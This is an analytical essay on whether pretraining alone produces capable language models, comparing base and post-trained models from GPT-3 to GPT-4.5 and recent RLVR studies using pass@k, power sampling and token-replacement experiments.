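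"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) presented the strongest evidence for pretraining alone, but it also gave reasons to doubt that more scaling would be enough. It argued that next-token prediction treats every token as equally important, that a useful assistant takes actions towards a goal instead of only making predictions, and that a model trained only on text lacks a lot of context about the physical world. It concluded that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and suggested learning the training objective from people or adding reinforcement learning. Amodei, Kaplan and Sutskever, three of the best-known advocates of scaling, co-wrote the paper and so put their names to the view that pretraining alone would probably fall short.

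Branwen recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that many researchers first dismissed the GPT-3 paper as a lot of computing for moderate gains on benchmarks, but that samples from the API won people over during the following months. He also repeated the maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. GPT-3's successes are therefore better evidence than its failures, since a failure might only mean that nobody had found the right prompt.

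GPT-3 was a real test of the standalone claim, that a prompted base model is itself a general intelligence. Tens of thousands of developers had a commercial reason to find good prompts, yet GPT-3 remained a useful text generator that couldn't be trusted with ordinary office work. A defender of the claim can still say that 175 billion parameters were too few. That was a reasonable reply in 2020, so it matters what happened to GPT-3's larger successors.

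### Why OpenAI replaced it

OpenAI put an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 on its API in January 2021, about seven months after the launch. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced on 27 January 2022 that the tuned models, called InstructGPT, were now the default. A base model was therefore OpenAI's standard product for about nineteen months.

Customers wanted to give GPT-3 instructions, but it continued text. Jan Leike, one of the researchers, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a random web page. InstructGPT's answer was that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them home. The researchers also asked both models in French for a short story about a frog that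 travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French, while InstructGPT began the story.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives the evidence for the switch from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank outputs. It used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning, 33,000 to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a good few-shot prompt.

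| Training run, 175 billion parameters | Computing power (petaflop/s-days) | Share of pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Instruction tuning only | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning version | 60 | 1.6% |

The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than a sixtieth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's raters preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. The InstructGPT paper concluded that spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building larger models, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

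Nearly half of the customers' requests were for a piece of writing, and only about 18% involved classification or answering questions, so the small model could beat GPT-3 without knowing more or reasoning better. On some standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the later training reversed most of this decline.

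OpenAI thought that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, an early form of Pachocki's answer that post-training harnesses what pretraining built. It reasoned that the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and so could teach the model only a little. This is plausible for InstructGPT, but the argument doesn't apply when a company uses a much larger share of its computing power for reinforcement learning.

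A cheaper and more convenient product replaced GPT-3 without anyone having to show that pretraining had stopped working. The change also affected the evidence, because once the tuned model was the default, most people based their opinions of language models on ones with post-training.

### The base models of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

GPT-3's less famous successor, the GPT-3.5 base model, also counts as an exception. OpenAI served it through the same API under the name code-davinci-002, which suggests a programming tool. OpenAI's fault notice *Degraded performance on text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002* (2023) shows that it was still running in February 2023. By the time of *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, AI safety researchers and creative writers had to apply to reach it through an intermediary. The same post includes a warning that the similarly named text-davinci models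 were not base models.

For a while, outsiders could use the base model of OpenAI's leading family at the time. It is weaker evidence than GPT-3 because OpenAI was already selling tuned models from that family for general work, and customers had little reason to find out how much the base model could do.

OpenAI also kept a base model, *davinci-002*, on sale for customers who had built on the original GPT-3. Its catalogue page, still online in May 2026, describes the model as having no training in instruction following. On that page, OpenAI rates the model's intelligence as low and recommends GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to most customers. The model's knowledge ends in September 2021, so it is not evidence about pretraining at a later scale.

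The public record on GPT-4's base model is thin. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered the model to researchers in a tweet, according to a customer's question on Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI in Foundry Models* forum. OpenAI granted access very selectively. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base and tuned models scored almost the same on multiple-choice exams, but outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison or extend it to harder problems.

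The fullest informal account comes from the pseudonymous researcher janus in *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion. janus generated four 100-token continuations at a time, picked the most promising one and continued from there. Technical text from the GPT-3.5 base model had contained a lot of nonsense. With the GPT-4 base model, all four continuations were often correct and insightful, and janus was mostly choosing which direction the text would take. Given a description of GPT models and a few paragraphs in janus's style, the GPT-4 base model reconstructed the main ideas of an essay janus had written about GPT models.

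GPT-4's base model was also harder to use. Older base models could continue a slightly incoherent prompt and work the flaw into the story, but GPT-4's tended to break down, and sometimes wrote a complaint about the gibberish and ended the text. Branwen suggested in the same discussion that a model trained on more and better text would draw stronger conclusions from every detail of a prompt, including details the writer hadn't intended.

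These impressions are only weak evidence. janus had used the model in depth only twice, was selecting among its outputs throughout, and was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to publish any of them. The impressions do raise a possible problem for testing the standalone claim. If stronger base models are more sensitive to flaws in the prompt, a careless test will underestimate them by more, and the gap between the results of poor and good testers will grow with scale.

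Branwen predicted in 2022 that the next large models would have new abilities nobody would know about, because few people would be able to experiment with them. He expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his most important wrong prediction, since ChatGPT's success pushed every company into releasing chatbots. But he was close to right about base models, because the public got GPT-4 with its post-training and only a small group ever saw the model without it.

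### Base weights that anyone can download

Open-weight base models partly fill the gap. Meta released the base version of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI later released DeepSeek-V3-Base and Kimi K2 Base. Anyone with enough hardware can prompt these models, sample from them thousands of times, train them further, and compare each with the tuned version from the same company.

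Running or training Llama 3.1 405B takes a lot of hardware. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, while a standard server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. Training needs far more memory, since the computer must also store the current adjustment to each weight and running averages of past adjustments. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion put this at 16 bytes per parameter. That comes to about 6.5 terabytes, or at least 81 H100s before counting working memory, and the commenter estimated around 100.

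The alternative for most people is the fine-tuning service that a company sells for its closed models. Branwen argued that such a service is unfit for this kind of research. OpenAI's version for GPT-4o reportedly trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If GPT-4o still can't do something after that, the reason may be that the training was too light, so the failure doesn't show that the model is incapable. With open base weights, a researcher at least knows what training took place.

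The three open models are better evidence about base models in general than about the frontier. Their tuned versions were among the strongest models with downloadable weights when they came out. But by the time DeepSeek-V3-Base and Kimi K2 Base were released, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which had an additional kind of training, already led in mathematics. The word "base" in a recent model's name also does not guarantee plain pretraining, since Olmo 3 Base was trained partly on instruction data.

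It's unclear whether any outsider can use the base models underlying the flagship models of 2026. Cotra and Denain report that OpenAI published losses for 13 of its base models in November 2026, but these only show how well each model predicts the company's own code. They don't let outsiders test the models on tasks such as writing a legal brief or proving a theorem. On the published evidence, the public therefore knows least about the direct results of the largest pretraining runs.

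### GPT-4.5

OpenAI put most of the new effort in GPT-4.5 into pretraining and did not train it to reason before answering. *Introducing GPT-4.5*, which OpenAI published on 27 February 2025, called it the company's largest model and presented it as a test of how far "unsupervised learning", OpenAI's term for pretraining, could go. It still wasn't a base model, because OpenAI post-trained it with some new techniques as well as instruction tuning and RLHF like those used for the earlier GPT-4o.

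OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a smaller model that it had trained to reason, at its high setting for reasoning effort.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA: difficult science questions | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024: school mathematics competition | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
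| SWE-Lancer Diamond: freelance programming jobs | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU: knowledge questions in many languages | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the comparison. On the AIME, which has 30 problems a year, GPT-4o got about 3 right, GPT-4.5 about 11 and o3-mini about 26. GPT-4.5 closed 68% of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini on GPQA, 35% on the AIME and 24% on SWE-bench Verified. It did best on questions that depend heavily on knowledge and worst on problems that take many steps in a row to solve. It beat o3-mini on the multilingual questions and the freelance jobs.

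The model's system card, a safety report that OpenAI (2025) published the same day, shows a similar pattern. On factual questions about real people, GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly, against 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. The evaluation group METR estimated that GPT-4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. That put it between GPT-4o and o1, though METR had only a week with an earlier version and used software that it had tuned for o1. On most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, GPT-4.5 scored below o1 and o3-mini, and OpenAI wrote in the card that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model".

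By OpenAI's own account, GPT-4.5 was the largest model it had built but was not at the frontier. Kahn (2025) reported the release in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, under a headline that described its capabilities as already lagging behind competitors. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, disagreed. In The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, he placed the model at the next order of magnitude of scale and argued that it had improved about as much as expected from earlier models.

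Chen and the critics could both be right. GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o are large, so scaling up pretraining still seems to work. People were disappointed because a smaller model with reasoning training had done better on the most closely watched tests. OpenAI also wrote at the launch that GPT-4.5 was too expensive to replace GPT-4o and that it might not keep the model on the API.

The point about improvement per dollar that explains why companies turned to reinforcement learning also applies to GPT-4.5. In early 2025, large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was new, so the first gains were cheap, while pretraining had already grown tenfold several times. The size that made GPT-4.5 interesting also made it a poor candidate for reinforcement learning, the training that was working best, because a very large model makes each of the many attempts slow and expensive. On this account,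 GPT-4.5 offered too little improvement for its cost at the time, and the result is weak evidence about what pretraining could achieve with a hundred times more computing power.

I find the explanation convincing as far as it goes, but it would be easy to lean on it too hard.

The explanation that the money would have gone further elsewhere fits almost any disappointing result from a large pretraining run, so it needs a prediction of its own to be worth much. One such prediction is that the same reasoning training should produce a better model from GPT-4.5's base than from GPT-4o's. OpenAI wrote that models with more pretraining would be a stronger foundation for reasoning, but it published no such comparison at launch.

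GPT-4.5 also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. OpenAI opens its announcement by describing a step forward in both pretraining and post-training, though it credits the results in its benchmark table to "purely scaling up unsupervised learning". It had also changed the architecture and trained the model partly on data derived from smaller models. Any of these changes may account for some of the gain over GPT-4o. Outsiders never got the base model, so they can't measure how much post-training added.

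### Which model could test which claim

The premise is therefore wrong for GPT-3 and, less clearly, for the base model of GPT-3.5. It holds much better from GPT-4 onwards, the period most people have in mind when they argue about scaling. The table compares each model with the loss, latent-ability, standalone and compute claims.

| Model | Frontier at the time? | Deployed? | Pretraining only? | Claim it could test |
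| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standalone, at 2020 scale; latent-ability, beside InstructGPT |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Yes | No | Latent-ability, beside GPT-3 |
| GPT-3.5 base (code-davinci-002) | Its family was | Yes, for a time | Yes, as far as outsiders know | Standalone and latent-ability |
| GPT-4 base | Its tuned version was | No, selected researchers only | Yes, as far as outsiders know | Standalone and latent-ability, but few people could run the test |
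| Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3-Base, Kimi K2 Base | Near it at best | Yes, as weights | In name; the training data may include worked answers | Latent-ability; standalone, below the largest scale |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | By size, but not by most scores | Yes | No | Loss, from OpenAI's own measurements; part of the compute claim |
| Base models behind 2026 flagships | Their tuned versions are | Unclear | Unclear | All but the compute claim, if outsiders had access |

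## What base models can do compared with their post-trained versions

The latent-ability claim is that post-training only brings out what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers can test this on small open models by comparing a base model with its post-trained version, but they first need a fair way to score the base model, which may not answer the question at all.

### How researchers score a base model

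In the simplest method, the researcher adds each option to a multiple-choice question in turn and calculates the probability that the model gives to that option's text. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains how this procedure distorts the result. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the three wrong ones 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. The other 96% belongs to text that isn't an option, so the researcher discards it and rescales the four options to total 100%. The right option now has 50%, and the model gets the question right. Suppose a larger model gives the right option 4% but one of the wrong ones 5%. It gets the question wrong, even though it gave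 the right option twice the probability that the smaller model did.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of base models on twelve benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. For about 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions, the log-probability of the right option correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75). When they rescaled the probabilities across the answer options, this held for only about 40% of questions, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. A base model can therefore improve at a question for a long time before its score changes.

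Random guessing also inflates multiple-choice scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) correct for this by converting a score Q to (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random), where Q_random is the score expected from guessing. A score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%.

Even with a corrected score, the model must name a letter immediately, without writing out its working. The method therefore understates any ability that depends on written steps, such as solving a problem that takes half a page of algebra. It can also overstate a model's ability, because recognising the best of four answers is easier than producing one.

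Few-shot prompting with worked solutions gets around this because the model writes out its working before it answers. But a researcher who gives the base and post-trained versions the same prompt will probably handicap one of them. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw base models produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt had no examples. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, reports that examples consistently made the finished model perform worse.

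### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version with RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability". The prompts contained worked explanations from a similar exam, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation before choosing a letter, so this was a better test than looking only at the probabilities of the answer options.

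The base model did better on 15 exams and the RLHF model on 13, sometimes by a wide margin.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | RLHF model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| SAT Writing | 44 | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |

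Many of these differences may be noise. The gap on the AMC 12 is three questions. Each question has five options, so the base model's 20% is what blind guessing would earn. Correcting for guessing reduces its score to zero and the RLHF model's to 15%. Neither version had much ability to compare on this exam, which depends more than the others on long chains of reasoning.

OpenAI didn't compare the base and post-trained versions on free-response questions, because its way of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Free-response questions are the part of an exam most like ordinary work. Multiple-choice questions can't show whether a model can write a sound argument from scratch, notice its own mistakes as it writes, or follow a plan for hours.

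The result is good evidence that the RLHF of 2023 added little knowledge. It says almost nothing about RLVR, which came later.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR to DeepSeek-V3-Base without instruction tuning it first. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

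DeepSeek used GRPO, the form of RLVR that compares several attempts at the same problem. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program rewarded those with the right final answer in the requested format. The model made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, and nobody showed it a worked solution.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 started at 15.6%. DeepSeek first reported a final score of 71.0%, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats, but the current text of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 77.9%. The model went from solving about 5 of the problems to solving about 21 or 23.

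The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model rechecked its work. Scores jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, so some of the improvement came from the higher limit.

DeepSeek gives pretraining a lot of the credit. It concluded that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can bring out that potential. The pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this text let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

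That may be right, but a single-attempt score can't establish it. A rise from 5 problems to 23 would look the same whether the model had learned to solve 18 new problems or had become reliable at problems it used to solve once in fifty tries. To tell which happened, researchers have to give the base model many more tries.

### Counting successes over many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

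pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model might solve each problem on a test with probability 0.02 per try, while its tuned version solves 80% of the problems with probability 0.6 per try and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 48% |
| 4 | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 64 | 73% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

The tuned model is 24 times better on the first try, but the base model overtakes it at 80 tries. Training therefore appears to have added a great deal of ability if judged only by the top row, and to have destroyed some if judged only by the bottom row.

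In practice, researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, would include a success. This estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of 64 sampled attempts succeeds, the estimate of pass@32 is 50%.

Real tests also mix easy problems with nearly impossible ones, so scores rise more slowly with additional tries than in the example. One small base model discussed below solves an average of 10% of competition problems on a single try. If every problem had the same p, it would solve about 82% within 16 tries, but it actually solves 31%.

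Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with versions whose only further training was RLVR. For mathematics, they tested the base and RLVR versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on up to six benchmarks. Both versions got the same prompt, without worked examples, which if anything put the base model at a disadvantage.

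With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the tuned models solved more problems than their base models on every benchmark. When success meant solving a problem at least once in k attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Another tuned model began almost 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but still lost its lead. In a separate training run, the tuned model's single-attempt score on its own training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

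Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all. On AIME 2024, one base model solved nearly all the problems that its tuned version solved. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the tuned model's solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

The base models may have been guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries, and a 23% chance in 256. A model that can rule out most of the 1,000 numbers would do better still, even if it couldn't solve any of the problems.

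Yue and colleagues read the models' working by hand to check whether correct answers came from sound reasoning or guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they examined the questions that each model got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. Each model had 25 such questions. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the tuned model did so for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, where the guessing objection is strongest, the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six questions they could judge. So guessing alone doesn't explain the result, but six questions are too few to estimate how much it inflated the AIME curves.

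Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by chance. The curves crossed there too, but Yue and colleagues started those comparisons from models that already had some post-training, since reinforcement learning on a pure base model tends to be unstable for code. The programming results therefore show that RLVR added little to an already tuned model, which is a weaker claim than the one about pretraining.

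A newer experiment found a smaller effect. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and sampled up to 512 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

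The base model matches its post-trained version at 256 attempts but doesn't clearly surpass it. A program graded only the final answers, so lucky guesses may account for part of both figures in the last row, which would tend to narrow the gap between them. The safest interpretation is that this kind of training leaves the set of solvable problems about the same size and makes the model far more reliable at solving them.

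All of these models are small, and a flagship's base model could gain even more from repeated attempts than they did. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts at HumanEval's short programming problems help a base model more when it has had more pretraining compute. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for larger models.

### Getting the gains without the training

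If reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α (they used 4) and rescales the results to sum to one. This makes likely responses much more likely and nearly eliminates unlikely ones.

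Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, which leads to a single continuation with a probability of 44%, or with step B, which leads to two continuations of 28% each. Squaring and renormalising the probabilities of the first step alone raises B from 56% to 62%. Doing the same to the probabilities of complete responses gives A 55%, because 0.44² is larger than 0.28² + 0.28². Power sampling can therefore favour a step that leads to one high-probability solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

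Nobody can list every possible response, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the two versions. It always accepts a sufficiently better rewrite and sometimes accepts a worse one. It does this ten times before moving to the next block. The procedure needs no training and no checker, but for a typical answer it generates 8.84 times as many tokens as normal. A faster version, *Power-SMC* (2026), reaches similar accuracy in one-fortieth to one-seventh of the time.

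The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained on a lot of mathematics. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sharpening one token at a time | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

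On MATH500, power sampling achieves 87% of GRPO's improvement without changing the model's weights. Even ordinary sharpening, a setting on most language models, achieves about two-thirds of it. Power sampling also beats GRPO on programming, which the GRPO model wasn't trained on. These results strongly support the latent-ability claim for problems of this difficulty.

The result doesn't hold on harder problems. When Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the MATH500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while GRPO reached 84.4%. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for their standard sampling and 23.1% for GRPO. Part of the disagreement on MATH500 arises because their standard sampling was already somewhat sharpened, which left less to gain. Long responses were also a problem on AIME, where the share that never reached a final answer rose from 12%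 to 22%.

Sharpening would fail on hard problems because it amplifies whatever response is already most likely. If that response is a fluent mistake, sharpening makes the mistake more common.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the GRPO model side by side, with the base model writing the text. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the researchers inserted the GRPO model's choice. This affected about 4% of the tokens.

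| What wrote the response | Single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the GRPO model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| GRPO model | 19.3% |

Opening the base model's answer with the word "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain from training, even though the word seems to have no mathematical content. Replacing 4% of the base model's tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain, and the model still did nearly all the algebra itself.

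But the small number of replaced tokens doesn't show whether the ability came from the base model or the GRPO model. If a grandmaster whispered one move in every 25 to a club player, the player might win many more games, but nobody would say the player had been that good all along, because the grandmaster supplied the important moves the player couldn't find. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't replace the GRPO model with simple rules. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at places where the tuned model often does so cut the score to 4.5%. Most of the useful replacements were ordinary changes of wording, with no obvious pattern that could be turned into a rule.

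An even smaller intervention seems to favour elicitation. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters (26 bytes). On harder tests, including AIME, they kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters as usual. Models trained to copy worked solutions needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

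Twenty-six bytes can't hold instructions for solving arithmetic problems. They might hold something like "work carefully and finish in this format", so the method must have been in the weights already. This favours pretraining only if nothing else had shaped the starting weights, which is unclear because Qwen2.5 comes in both base and instruction-tuned versions. GSM8K is also easy by current standards, and 13 numbers may be enough to bring out school arithmetic but not research-level mathematics.

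### Evidence that post-training adds ability

Post-training can add ability when a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, because these can teach it things it would hardly ever have produced by itself. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's at every k they measured. The dispute is therefore about reinforcement learning, where the model learns only from its own attempts.

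Two papers from 2025 argue that reinforcement learning can also expand what a model can solve. *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues, argues that it does so if training goes on long enough. This is a fair challenge to the negative results, since Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change theirs. The GRPO model that Zhang and colleagues tested came from step 460 of its run, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. A result from a short run on a small model may be weak evidence about the effects of training a flagship model.

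In the other paper, Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills by composing old ones. A model may know how to apply f and how to apply g, but fail to apply g to the result of f. If reinforcement learning teaches it to chain the two, whether it has gained a new ability depends on whether we count the chain or only its parts. Much of mathematics consists of known steps in a new order, so counting the chain seems closer to what people usually mean by ability.

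In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) suggest that ordinary runs stall because the problems that would extend a model's range are the ones it fails on every attempt, which give GRPO no training signal. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they picked ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it narrowly failed to solve, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to those 20, and then ran GRPO.

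Across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points compared with the starting models, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points. This isn't a clean comparison with pretraining, because at least three of the five starting models already had some post-training. The new material also came from the teacher, not from reinforcement learning. Still, the experiment shows that a few dozen well-chosen solutions can help a model solve problems that it had failed to solve in hundreds of attempts. Companies that include human or model-written solutions in their training could well be adding ability this way, even if reinforcement learning adds none by itself.

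Tools may also change the answer. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a model that could search a small collection of texts. To find the nationality of a film's director, the model must search for the director's name, then search again using that name. A model that can search only once per attempt can't do this, however many attempts it gets. They therefore limited both the number of attempts and the number of searches per attempt when measuring success.

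Zhai and colleagues gave each model 64 attempts, with up to five searches, at each of 100 of these two-step questions. The starting model solved 77. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, including five that the starting model had missed, but it missed one that the starting model had solved. A third model, trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions, solved 73. They conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do.

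Six questions are weak evidence for that. If training made no difference and each question was equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Zhai and colleagues call the effect on two-step questions substantial and the effect on questions with two independent searches small, but in both cases five questions were gained and one was lost. They also started from an instruction-tuned model. The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is more convincing. Of the ten two-step questions that only one of the two trained models solved, the one trained with reinforcement learning solved nine.

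Their explanation also makes the gain sound like elicitation. Reinforcement learning made the agent favour search strategies it already used, and mainly improved how it combined what it found.

The best evidence for new ability may be a by-product of the token-replacement experiment. At 256 attempts, the base model and the GRPO model of Zhang and colleagues each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, while the base model with the GRPO model's token choices inserted solved 67.5%. This improvement is statistically significant relative to the GRPO model but falls just short of significance relative to the base model. The GRPO model's choices therefore seem to help with more than the problems it solves most reliably itself. Its own pass@k score may understate what it learned, because training also made its responses so alike. In 16 responses to a problem, it produced about 3 different openings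 on average, compared with nearly 16 for the base model.

No experiment of this kind can prove that an ability was completely absent. A language model gives every token some probability, so it will eventually write any proof unless the sampling method throws out unlikely tokens. Zhai and colleagues define the limit of a model's ability as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that definition gives almost every model the same limit. The latent-ability claim is therefore useful only if it specifies a number of attempts, and the evidence mostly supports the claim at a few hundred attempts for mathematics problems that small models can sometimes solve.

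### Whether one success in hundreds is enough

A base model that solves a problem once in 256 tries may support the claim that the ability is latent, but it is useful only to someone who can identify the correct attempt, and someone who can do that easily may not have needed the model.

Sometimes a proof checker or a set of software tests can pick out a correct answer from thousands of attempts, and then pass@k measures something a customer could use. In the worked example, the base model needs 80 tries to match its tuned version, which is expensive for a homework problem but may be acceptable for an important theorem. This doesn't support the claim that pretraining alone suffices, however, because the base model still depends on the checker.

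The usual substitute for a checker is to have the model make many attempts and take the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues' results, averaged over the four competition years, show how much performance this loses compared with a checker.

| Model | One attempt | Most common of 16 answers | At least one of 16 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% |
| After GRPO | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% |

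Even when the base model makes 16 attempts and the most common answer is chosen, it does worse than the tuned model does on its first try. The base model found a correct answer to 30% of the problems, but on nearly half of those a wrong answer was more common. Voting doesn't help when a model succeeds only once in hundreds of tries, because the right answer will almost never be the most common one. Many valuable tasks, such as writing legal opinions, don't allow a vote because no two outputs are word for word the same.

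On this evidence, pretraining gives small models many abilities that they can't use reliably, and post-training makes those abilities reliable. A defender of pretraining can reasonably say that giving a model the abilities is harder and more important. But we wouldn't consider a person a mathematician if they could prove a theorem only once in 256 attempts and couldn't tell which attempt was correct.

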